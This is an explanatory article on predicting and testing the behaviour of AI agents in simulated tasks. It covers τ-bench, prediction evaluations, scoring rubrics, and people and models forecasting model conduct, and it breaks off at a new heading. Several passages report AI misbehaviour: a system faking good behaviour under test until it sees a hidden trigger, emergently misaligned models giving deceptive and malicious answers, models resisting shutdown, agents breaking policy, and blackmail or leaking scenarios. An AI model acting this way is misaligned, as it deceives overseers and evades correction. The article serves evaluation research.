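# Predicting how AI agents will behave in simulated tasks and checking the predictions

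## What it means to test a prediction about an AI agent

Behaviour prediction for AI agents means writing down what an AI system will do in a task, then running the system and comparing the record with the prediction. It matters to developers and regulators because they must make decisions about a system's release before they have seen it in use. In this field, an agent is a language model (a program that answers text with text), or another AI system, that acts over several steps, usually by calling tools such as a database query or a payment function. The software that turns a model into an agent by supplying tools, standing instructions and memory is called a scaffold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes testing a model, which checks whether the output is correct, from testing an agent, which checks whether it behaved correctly over time. *Position: Behavioral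 Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) goes further and treats the agent and its environment together as the unit of study. On that view, a prediction that names only the model is incomplete, because the same model may act differently with other tools or another customer.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, places an agent in an imitation online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written policy and 15 tools for reading and changing the records. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. Her instructions, which the agent never sees, tell her to prefer whichever saves more money and to ask for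 both amounts. The agent has to learn her preference by talking to her, calculate the two amounts (54.04 for the return, 41.64 for the exchange) and file the return. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent told her both amounts.

An episode is one such run from start to finish. It is a simulated task because the tools and the customer are imitations, so no parcel moves and no card receives a refund. Companies also test agents this way before letting them serve real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agent with tools that keep their real format but return invented responses wherever a real call would change something. A batch of 100 episodes takes under ten minutes. The tests do not cover the real systems behind the tools,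 with their delays, lasting records and side effects.

Two episodes of the same task can end differently because both language models choose their words partly at random. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of retail episodes, but its chance of succeeding at the same task eight times out of eight was about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, eight straight successes would have happened about 2% of the time. The gap means that GPT-4o almost always succeeded at some tasks and almost always failed at others, and the average describes neither group. Predictions about agents are therefore usually about a rate in a condition, which is one version of a task with the features under study held fixed. For example, Mei Davis could be patient in one condition and press the agent to hurry in another. A forecaster (the person, model or statistical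 method that makes the prediction) might then predict that the agent will file the return without asking her to confirm it in 5% of episodes in the first condition and 20% in the second.

### Capability and conduct

That last prediction is about whether the agent asks for the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that skips this step can still receive full marks, since the program checks only the database and the two figures. A forecaster could therefore predict every success correctly and still be wrong about every confirmation. Success is a matter of capability, while asking for confirmation is a matter of conduct. Researchers often call the tendencies behind conduct propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do.

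Ability and propensity also interact. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender, so it regularly fails to produce the best allocation even though it can. A score for ability misses this. In item response theory, the statistical theory of test scores, the chance of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply success sets in, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability therefore never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit l and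 an upper limit u. For example, in a choice between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, and a system can miss it by being too timid or too reckless.

The researchers used this model to estimate the propensities of six families of language models on one set of questions, then predicted their behaviour on tasks left out of the estimate. Propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either did alone, which is good evidence for treating them as separate quantities. The result is weaker evidence about agents, because the researchers had deliberately pushed the language models towards one pole or the other, and the questions they built for the study were multiple-choice and easy enough that ability would not decide the answer.

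Conduct is also harder to check than success. It often has no answer key, so a grader (a person, a program or another language model) has to label what the agent did. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) points out a more troubling difference. A system would struggle to hide a skill once developers trained it directly on a task that needs the skill, but it could easily look well-behaved during a test. When an agent behaves well in a simulation, as predicted, it may therefore be pretending, whereas an agent mostly can't fake success at a task.

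### Chan's prediction evaluation

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alan Chan describes a procedure for grading the forecaster as well as the system, called a prediction evaluation. Someone runs an initial set of evaluations on a model and gives the results to a forecaster, such as the evaluation team of the company that built the model. The forecaster then predicts how the model will behave on a separate set, the test evaluations, without running them and under limits on what else they may know or do. Finally, a judge compares the predictions with the test results.

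Chan describes how this could work in an imagined licensing regime. A developer submits a model together with its evaluations. The regulator builds test evaluations in the same category of task but with a wider variety of inputs. It describes each test in detail to the developer, in a monitored setting where the developer cannot run them. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares the predictions with what the model did. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator may ask for more evaluations, impose closer monitoring, or block the release until predictions improve. Chan puts chance at 50%, which holds only if success and failure are about equally common. If a model passes nine tests in ten, a forecaster who always answers yes scores 90%, so predictions should be judged by whether they beat a simple baseline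 like this one.

This example tests capability, but the same procedure can test conduct. For agents, Chan suggests changing the available tools, or how the environment responds, between the initial and test evaluations. In the shop example, the forecaster might see results for patient customers and have to predict how often the agent skips confirmation with customers in a hurry. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) sets a stricter version of the problem for language models that reason before answering. The forecaster sees a single run and must predict, for example, how consistent the answer will be across reruns, without running the model on any related prompt.

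The score measures a person's or method's understanding of how results carry over from tested situations to untested ones. A low score shows that whoever vouches for the model has a poor record of predicting what it will do, so Chan thinks a regulator could then treat a developer's safety claims as less credible. A low score does not show that the model itself is dangerous.

Chan argues in a footnote that real conditions vary too much for anyone to test them all. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that a developer unsure how far its evaluations generalise could run more of them instead of making predictions. According to this objection, if the additional results also look safe, then perhaps the developer is justified in trusting the model, even if some of those results were surprising.

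Testing an agent under every condition it might meet is impractical. Suppose that ten features of a customer-service task matter, such as the customer's mood or the wording of the policy, and that each can take three values. That makes 59,049 conditions. With a batch of 100 episodes per condition and ten minutes per batch, roughly Nubank's pace, running the batches one after another would take about 410 days. More computers would shorten this, but the tests would still miss requests that no evaluator has thought of, which users regularly make. Tests can also be too small to reveal rare behaviours. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test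 of 1,000.

The objection still holds when there are few conditions and each takes little time and money to run, because running them is then better than guessing. A prediction evaluation also has a finite test set, so the same limit on testing applies to it. But it does give forecasters a track record, and if a forecaster has been right about many conditions they had not seen, there is some reason to take their next prediction seriously. Chan also raises the possibility that nobody predicts evaluation results well, or that everyone does about equally well, in which case that would be worth learning once but there would be little point in grading developers case by case.

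Hubinger, whose earlier post Chan credits with briefly discussing the idea, doubts that the track record would transfer to the cases that matter most. A system might behave well until it has an opportunity to misbehave, perhaps when it sees a signal that testers cannot produce. The usual example is a system that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody knows how to factor. Accurate forecasts on ordinary tasks may be no evidence of how the system would behave in that case. Hubinger also observes that a forecaster could do well without understanding anything, for example by training a similar model and watching what it does. This weakens Chan's use of accuracy as a sign of understanding, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know how often an agent will skip a confirmation. The doubt about transfer applies to both uses. Very precise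 predictions over many varied situations may be hard to make without some grasp of the mechanism. Even if that makes failed predictions informative, successful ones are not enough to call a system safe.

### When the forecast comes and when the data come

A system can get a good result without making a correct prediction. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, give the example of a negotiating assistant, which may get a good deal without having foreseen how the other side would respond. They audited 113 works on systems that model other agents or their physical surroundings. In nine, the main evaluation measured a real person's response to an action that the system or the experimenter had chosen, and only two of those nine compared an explicit forecast with the response. The audit covers predictions about people rather than AI agents, but it shows how easily researchers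 can leave out the forecast.

How much a test shows depends largely on whether the outcomes already existed when the forecaster made the prediction. In the simplest case, the forecaster commits to a prediction before anyone has run the agent under the conditions in question. Nobody can then have leaked the result, fitted the method to it, or chosen the conditions because they gave good results. This kind of test comes closest to the position of a developer before a release. However, it is slow and usually yields few outcomes, so one success may be luck. A forecaster who controls the runs can also bias the result by stopping when the numbers favor the prediction.

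An outcome-blinded forecast comes from someone who has not seen the results, though the results may already exist. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the instructions and the log of its own work after each run, then forecast the score that the work would receive on hidden test cases. Every model was too optimistic on average, by 13 to 40 points. Because the models had not seen the scores, this is a fair test of whether they can judge finished work. It does not test whether they could have predicted their own actions, since they made the forecasts after the run and with the log available. Any outcome-blinded test also depends on how well the results were hidden, and people who knew the results may still have influenced which cases were included.

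Researchers at OpenAI estimate how often a new model will misbehave by taking past conversations with an older model and having the new one write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the predictions for GPT-5.4 "pre-registered", a term that ordinarily implies a dated record made before the data come in. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), uses the more exact term "outcome-blinded". The team froze these predictions before inspecting the measurements from real use, but they incorporated a change to the method made after GPT-5.4 was already public. For earlier models, the team applied the method retrospectively to releases whose results it already had. The paper's correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates pools both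 kinds of prediction, and 40 of its 60 data points come from the retrospective part.

Those 40 are retrospective tests, in which researchers try a forecasting method on old outcomes that they withhold from the method. They can compare several methods on hundreds of outcomes in an afternoon. Such tests are better for ruling out methods than for confirming them. There is little reason to trust a method on new data if it fails on old data, but a method may succeed because its designers knew the outcomes and could keep adjusting it until it fit. The inputs can also include information that would be unavailable when making a real prediction. According to Jiang and Wang, Bhat and colleagues (2022) predicted a person's trust in a robot partly from an outcome already observed at the same site, which nobody would have known before acting.

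If the forecaster is a language model, it may have read the published results during training. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) therefore recommends using at least two forecasting models from developers other than the subject's, including, where possible, one trained before the study appeared. Even cleanly separated old data can still mislead a forecaster, because somebody chose which situations went into the archive. Jiang and Wang note that people may make concessions when they already expect agreement, so a model trained on records can learn that concessions precede agreement without learning whether a concession would help in other situations. An archive of agent runs has the same weakness if its builders included a hurried customer only in tasks where they already expected trouble.

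## Turning a statement about behaviour into a prediction that can fail

People who know an agent well tend to describe in words what it will do before they put numbers on it. Suppose a shop plans to let an agent handle refund requests. Someone who has worked with the agent predicts that it will seldom break the refund policy, but will do so more often when the customer pleads urgency, and most often when the agent also cannot reach a supervisor.

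The prediction involves two features, the customer's urgency and the supervisor's availability. Together they give four conditions, and the forecaster writes down a rate of policy violations for each.

| | Supervisor available | No supervisor available |
|---|---|---|
| Customer does not plead urgency | 2% | 5% |
| Customer pleads urgency | 8% | 20% |

These rates preserve the comparisons in the original sentence. Urgency raises the rate from 2% to 8%, and the rate is highest when both pressures are present. The forecast also gives a rate of 5% for a condition the sentence leaves out, a calm customer with no supervisor in reach. Three of the 24 possible orderings of the four conditions fit the sentence, depending on where the missing condition falls, and the forecast specifies one of them.

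The sentence also doesn't specify how often violations occur, since "most often" would be as true of 9% as of 20%. If the effects of the two pressures added up, the combined rate would be 11%, because urgency adds 6 points to the original 2% and the supervisor's absence adds 3. The forecaster expects the effects to multiply. Urgency makes a violation four times as likely and the supervisor's absence makes it two and a half times as likely, so the combined rate would be 20%. A colleague who expects the effects to add up could accept the sentence but reject this forecast.

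### How readers interpret "seldom"

Without the numbers, readers would have to decide for themselves how often "seldom" is. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises over half a century of research on how people translate such words into numbers, mostly words for probability. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that different populations broadly agreed on most of them. The main exception was "possible", which some readers placed near zero and others near 50%. Other researchers found that people translate negative expressions such as "unlikely" less precisely than positive ones.

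Individuals can interpret the same probability word very differently, even where averages agree. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists median judgements that Fagen-Ulmschneider published in 2015. "Likely" has a median of 70% with a spread of about 11 points either way, and "unlikely" has a median of 20% with a spread of 15. If the forecaster had called the agent "unlikely" to break the policy, a typical reader might have understood 20%, which is the forecast for the worst of the four conditions.

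Describing the same behaviour with "unlikely" instead of "likely" changes the number again. In the human data that Petridis and colleagues use, the average values for the two words add up to 85 instead of 100. People who hear that an agent is likely to follow the policy will therefore infer, on average, a violation rate about 15 points higher than people who hear that the agent is unlikely to break it.

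According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same expression of likelihood as a higher probability when the event is common. They also read it as a higher probability when the event has severe consequences, even when researchers hold its frequency constant. If an improper refund is both rare and costly, its rarity would lower the probability a reader infers and its cost would raise it.

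Language models often act as forecasters or graders, but using them doesn't remove the problem. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign numbers to eleven expressions, which did not include "seldom". The models ranked the expressions as people do but mostly gave higher values. For "possible", they averaged about 51, compared with 37 for people. Asking for an explanation made most models more self-consistent but increased the differences between models.

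Words of this kind can also describe either frequency or confidence. In "the agent will seldom break the policy", "seldom" describes frequency across episodes, while in "urgency will probably make violations more common", "probably" describes the forecaster's confidence in the claim. A forecaster can be 90% sure that a rate is below 5%, so a written prediction should state the two numbers separately.

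### Deciding what counts

A rate of 2% means little until the forecaster has said what to count and what to divide by. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which compares forecasting methods on nine evaluations, clearly defines a violation for a case much like the refund agent. In its version of τ²-bench, a later benchmark in the same family as τ-bench, the agent works for an airline under a policy of about 1,300 words. A simulated customer demands something the policy forbids and keeps pushing. The software does not block forbidden changes. An episode counts as a violation if the agent makes any consequential change to the records. The researchers tally handoffs to a human separately, not as violations. A program can apply this rule to the log without anyone judging what the agent meant.

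The refund forecaster could adopt a similar rule and count an episode as a violation if the agent issues a refund that the written policy forbids. This rule excludes two cases that the original sentence might have covered: an agent that promises an improper refund but never issues it, and an agent that refuses a refund to a customer who was entitled to one. The forecaster may want to predict those as separate events. If the definition isn't fixed beforehand, a forecaster who sees few improper refunds but many broken promises can pick whichever definition makes the forecast correct.

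A forecast should also specify the denominator of its rate. Blandfort and Pawar's airline tasks all contain a forbidden request, and the refund forecast likewise covers only customers who ask for something they are not entitled to. If only one customer in ten does so, 2% of those episodes is 0.2% of all episodes. The unit can change the figure just as much. Williams and colleagues, who forecast the behaviour of OpenAI's models, report misbehaviour per 100,000 model turns. If each refund episode had ten agent turns and at most one improper refund, a violation in 20% of episodes would be a violation in 2% of turns.

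Conditions can be vague too. Suppose the simulation represents the missing supervisor by making the agent's transfer tool return an error. An agent that never tries to transfer the customer won't learn that the supervisor is missing, so the two supervisor conditions will be identical for that agent. Stating in the agent's standing instructions that no supervisor is on duty would avoid this. "Pleads urgency" also needs a script. For example, the customer could say in the first message that rent is due today and repeat it after the first refusal.

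Finally, the forecast has to specify the agent's model, instructions, tools and settings, as well as the model that plays the customer. Blandfort and Pawar treat the same model with reasoning off and with low reasoning as separate entries, and they found that reasoning changed the behaviour they were trying to predict.

### From weak claims to strong ones

Once the definitions are settled, a forecaster can still make a weaker or stronger claim. Williams and colleagues checked whether their list of misbehaviours had missed an important kind, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones. They call the last check the most ambitious. The table below uses the refund agent to show more levels than these three, from the weakest claim to the strongest. The interval is invented, like the rest of the example.

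| Type of claim | Refund example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The agent will break the policy at least once when both pressures are present | No violation in 100 episodes |
| Direction | With a supervisor available, urgency will raise the violation rate | The same rate or a lower one with urgency |
| Ranking | From lowest to highest: neither pressure, no supervisor, urgency, both | Any two conditions in the wrong order |
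| Interval | With both pressures, the rate will be between 10% and 35% | A rate outside the interval |
| Exact rate | With both pressures, the rate will be 20% | Distance from 20%: the further away, the worse |

Whether a prediction that a behaviour will occur comes true depends heavily on the number of episodes. If an agent breaks the policy in 2% of ordinary episodes, there is still about a 13% chance that 100 episodes will contain no violation. No finite test can establish that a behaviour will never occur, so Williams and colleagues set a threshold. They predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. In their sample of roughly 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the auditors confirmed ten or more cases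 of a new kind, the team would not claim that the prediction had held. This reasoning assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times and that there are no more than ten new kinds. If the audit is less thorough, finding nothing supports the prediction much less.

A claim about direction is easy to check, but someone with no knowledge will be right about half the time, and being right may not be very informative. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) discusses a set of radio puzzles in which GPT-4o solved about 65% of the easier, on-air puzzles and 6% of the off-air ones. A designer who had guessed only that the off-air puzzles were harder would have been right, but would also have been right if the model had solved 60% of them. The paper's method is meant to replace such guesses with a predicted score for a named model.

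The direction of a small change is hard to predict, for reasons that have little to do with the forecaster's skill. Williams and colleagues predicted whether rates of disallowed content, such as hate or harassment, would rise or fall between successive OpenAI models. They were right in 20 of 27 comparisons, and in 12 of the 13 where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The second figure makes the forecasts look better than they were, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting the size of the change as well as its direction, for instance that urgency will at least double the violation rate. A forecast can also get the direction right but the rate wrong. The team correctly predicted that extremist content would become more common with GPT-5.4, but they forecast 1.3 cases per 100,000 turns and the real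 figure was 4.6.

Ranking all four refund conditions correctly is harder, since a random guess has a one in 24 chance of being right. But the ranking can be correct even when the predicted rates are wrong. A forecast of 12%, 15%, 18% and 30% has the same order as the refund forecast and is 10 points higher in every condition. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use a correlation to check whether predicted rates rise and fall with the measured ones. They check the level of the predicted rates separately, using the average error and its direction. Ranking conditions with similar rates also takes many episodes. If the true rates were exactly 5% and 8%, a test with 100 episodes in each condition would put them in the wrong order about one time in six.

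An interval limits the rate directly, and the forecaster chooses how wide to make it. An interval from 0% to 100% cannot fail, but one that is too narrow can fail by chance even when the forecaster is right about the true rate. For example, if the true rate is exactly 20%, about 3% of tests with 100 episodes will produce a result outside 12% to 28%. The forecaster has to widen the interval further to allow for doubt about the true rate. Intervals for different conditions may overlap, so a set of correct intervals does not guarantee a correct ranking.

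An exact rate implies all the other claims, but it rarely matches the observed rate exactly. Even if the true rate is 20%, 100 episodes will contain exactly 20 violations only about 10% of the time. It makes more sense to measure how far off the forecast was than to mark it right or wrong, and the scoring rule should be set when the forecast is made.

Predictions of no difference need a margin. Suppose a second forecaster thinks the supervisor's absence won't affect calm customers at all. A small test might find no clear difference only because it was too small to detect one. The forecaster could predict that the two rates will differ by less than 2 points. Blandfort and Pawar set a similar margin, 0.05 in correlation, when they tested whether asking a model about itself predicts its behaviour better than asking it about AI agents in general. They decided beforehand which conclusion each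 result would allow. If the whole 95% confidence interval lay inside the margin, they could call the two equivalent. If only its upper end lay below the margin, they could say that any advantage of asking the model about itself was smaller than 0.05. An interval that included zero and extended to the margin or beyond would support neither conclusion.

### Grading predictions written in words

Some predictions about behaviour can't be expressed as a rate. The refund forecaster might also predict how the agent will break the policy, for example by recording undamaged goods as damaged so that the refund looks legitimate. The forecaster could choose from a list of methods, but the list would give away part of the answer. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Accuracy generally fell from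 multiple choice to free text, and fell again for numerical answers. Lucky guesses may explain part of the first drop, since the multiple-choice questions had only three or four options.

Scoring a free-text prediction requires a rubric, a written scheme for awarding marks. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, written critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number, and scales that describe several levels fall in between. Sehwag and colleagues' experts wrote up to ten rubric items for each free-text question, yet the final mark was 0 or 1, so a prediction that is right in most respects can score the same as one that is entirely wrong.

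Partial credit avoids this. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses marks of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for how clearly a model's response shows a behaviour, and a similar scale would suit the refund prediction. The prediction could earn 1 if the agent falsely recorded damage in more than half of the violations, 0.5 if the agent recorded a false reason of any kind in more than half but damage in no more than half, 0.2 if it recorded false reasons in some violations but no more than half, and 0 if it never recorded one. The levels should not overlap, because otherwise two graders could both follow the rubric and give the same prediction different marks. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026) sets the same condition for its marking schemes.

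A rubric's leniency determines what it can test. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) instructs its grader to be charitable. A set of five predictions about a model's odd habit passes if at least one would help a reader recognise the habit. Predictions don't need to give exact quantities, so "multiple times" matches "three times". This is reasonable for checking whether a forecaster has identified the right behaviour, but it couldn't distinguish a 2% violation rate from a 20% one.

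A precise rubric may matter more than a capable grader. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six inexpensive model configurations graded answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. With an explicit rubric, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from including the official answer. An agent's behaviour doesn't come with an official answer, so somebody has to write one from the logs, and people may disagree about what the logs show.

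Changing what counts as a correct prediction can greatly change a forecaster's score. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read sets of training data and guess which of eight behaviours each would produce in a language model. When only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to produce counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing. After the study ended, the team found that many datasets produced several of the behaviours, so they accepted any of these as correct. The researchers' accuracy rose to 63%, but random guessing would now be right 50% of the time. The same change raised the score of a version of GPT-5.6 from 57% to 86%, mostly because it often answered that the model would resist being shut down. About 67% of the datasets produced that behaviour, so a forecaster who always gave this answer, without reading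 the data, would have scored higher than the researchers.

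## Asking people or language models for the forecast

The refund forecaster in the earlier example used experience with the agent to predict four violation rates. Someone without that experience could ask other people or a language model, perhaps the same one that runs the agent. Either can produce a forecast in minutes for a condition that nobody has tested. Researchers have tested such forecasts, more often on single answers than on long episodes with tools, and both people and models have mostly done badly.

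### People predicting GPT-4o's choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 300 people in the United States. In January 2025, the participants made nine choices for themselves about small sums of money. For example, they decided how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They then predicted the average choice an AI chatbot would make in each of the same problems when told to act for a busy user. They read the chatbot's exact instructions but did not learn which model it was. Each prediction within 10% of the true average earned them ten cents. The researchers calculated that average from GPT-4o's choices, using a prompt that made it answer without reasoning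 first.

| Problem | Average human choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens staked on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

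In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection and measure it with a score they fixed in advance. The score is the distance from the average prediction to the average human choice, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance from the prediction to GPT-4o's choice. It is 0 if the prediction matches people and 1 if it matches GPT-4o. The nine scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The highest was for gifts to a stranger, where the prediction was 4.4 tokens from the human average and 17.3 from GPT-4o's (4.4/21.7 = 0.20).

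Even these scores are slightly too high, because the formula doesn't account for whether a prediction differs from the human average in the right direction. In the gamble, GPT-4o staked less than people did, but the participants predicted that it would stake more. The human average would have been a more accurate prediction, but it would have scored 0, while theirs scored 0.15. In the other eight problems, the predictions differed from the human average in the right direction, but not by nearly enough.

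Participants who gave away more also predicted that GPT-4o would give away more. The researchers call this self-projection and measure it with a regression slope, which is how much a person's prediction rises for each extra token in their own choice. GPT-4o's average is the same no matter who predicts it, so forecasters with accurate beliefs would have a slope of zero. The slopes ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, all clearly above zero. The slope for gifts was 0.35, so someone who gives 40 tokens would predict a gift about 10 tokens larger than someone who gives 10.

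To check whether participants were just repeating their own remembered answers, the researchers included a prediction about sharing 200 tokens, which nobody had faced as a choice. How much people had given in the other sharing problems explained 10% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their stakes in the two gambles explained less than 4%. This suggests people project a trait, such as generosity, and not just a remembered number.

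Both effects fit into one formula. If A is the average human choice in a problem, a is one person's choice, and b is the AI's choice minus A, then that person's prediction of the AI's choice is A + ρ(a − A) + r·b, plus random error. Accurate beliefs would mean ρ = 0 and r = 1. The regression slope estimates ρ, and the accuracy score estimates r. The estimates of r were between 0.08 and 0.20, so the participants allowed for at most a fifth of the real difference between GPT-4o and people.

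He and colleagues also use the formula to work out when a person would wrongly let an AI decide for them. A user who cannot study a problem in detail and makes a default choice has an average loss of σ², where σ measures how much the best choice varies from problem to problem. The AI uses the details but always misses the best choice by b, for a loss of b², so delegating is better only if b is smaller than σ. A user with r = 0.15 believes that the AI misses by only 0.15b, and so delegates whenever b is below about 6.7σ. If a developer improves the AI so that b falls from 7σ to 6σ, this forecasting error leads the user to start delegating and end up worse off than before. The experiment did not test whether people delegate in this way.

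In September 2025, the team repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead. The slopes were similar and mostly somewhat higher, but the average predictions were far more accurate. Participants predicted gifts of 24 tokens when people gave 20, and 56% cooperation when 55% cooperated. The researchers put little weight on this contrast because the two groups differed in their demographics. It would still be expected, because forecasters' projections roughly average out to the right answer when they come from the population they are predicting, but not when they are predicting a system that differs from all of them.

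The researchers found no evidence that participants with more experience using generative AI predicted more accurately or projected much less. Participants used generative AI on about two days a week on average.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one's choices may be closer to what people expect. Self-projection could persist, since people with different tastes would still make different predictions about the same model. Unlike refund requests handled by an agent, each problem needed only one answer and involved no tools or customer. The forecasters also had no earlier choices by the chatbot to consult. A manager who would never bend the refund policy for a crying customer may likewise underestimate how often an agent will, but the experiment did not test predictions of an agent's conduct over several steps.

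### Researchers predicting experiments

Specialists have missed important results too. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The team surveyed experts before publishing and found that the result was highly unexpected. The researchers add, in the supplement to a later *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, that to their knowledge nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

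This surprise is weak evidence about how often experts are wrong, because few people had any reason to write down a prediction for that particular training run, and researchers are more likely to publish results that surprise them. It does show that the forecasts described so far can miss behaviours nobody thought to list. A forecaster could have correctly predicted how often the insecure-code model would write insecure code, give unhelpful answers and refuse, and still have missed its most important behaviour.

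Even when given a list of the right behaviours, eight in all, the machine-learning researchers in Ye and colleagues' study did only moderately better than chance. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that both researchers and current AI models were poor at predicting the results of AI safety experiments.

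### Asking a model about itself

The model under test might be a better source of forecasts, since it produces the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tested this on nine evaluations. Five need only a short exchange and measure whether yes-or-no decisions on loans, jobs and parole depend on a person's demographics, how many exam questions the model answers correctly, how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it earns more points by picking an answer it believes is wrong, and how often it lies under pressure. In the other four, the model acts as an agent. One offers a forbidden tool that works as well as the permitted one and applies growing pressure to use it. Two use the airline agent described earlier, with one counting forbidden changes and the other counting handoffs to a human. The last threatens the model's goals and gives it an opportunity to blackmail someone,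 leak documents or let a person die.

The researchers ran twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low. They compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates in each evaluation's conditions. In the exam evaluations, each subject is a condition. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates on conditions the researchers had set aside for a single final test. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measurements, and 0 means they are unrelated.

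| What the forecast is based on | Question or method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | How often would you do this? | +0.04 |
| | How often would capable AI agents in general do this? | +0.16 |
| | Which of two conflicting values would guide you? | +0.09 |
| | In which of two situations would you be more likely to do this? | +0.22 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | How often would you do this? | +0.19 |
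| | Claude Sonnet 4 reads the same record and answers | +0.28 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 reads the record as one block of text | +0.30 |
| The exact test items | How often would you do this? | +0.24 |
| | How often would capable AI agents in general do this? | +0.28 |
| | Average of the other models' predictions about themselves | +0.35 |
| | On which of two items would you be more likely to do this? | +0.22 |
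| The model's behaviour in newly written scenarios | Scenarios written from the description | +0.14 |
| | Scenarios written with the exact items in view | +0.11 |
| Other models only | Their measured behaviour in the same conditions | +0.53 |
| | Their answers about themselves, from the description | +0.10 |

Asking the model how often it would do something gave the worst result, partly because many models gave the same answer for every condition. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to 0% of objections in every exam subject. A constant forecast cannot rank conditions, so it counts as a correlation of zero. When Llama saw the exact questions, its predictions reached a correlation of +0.20. The average rate at which other models gave in, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, reached +0.37.

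Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways to avoid the constant zeros. They borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents see a list of behaviours and state only how many apply, so they never have to admit to the sensitive one. The difference between the totals with and without that item gives its rate. On the four evaluations where they tried this, the correlation was 0.00. Asking in slang and remarking that models do this all the time produced a correlation of +0.47 for Llama 4 Maverick on the forbidden-tool test, but only zeros or noise from the other models. Explaining precisely how the test worked could make the predictions worse. In the test where wrong answers earned extra points, the average rate that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted for itself fell from 75% to zero once the prompt explained what the test counted.

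Seeing the exact items helped more, but the correlation was still low, at +0.24. Random error in the measured rates limits how high any forecaster can score, and the typical prediction reached about a quarter of that limit.

### Asking the same question about AI agents in general

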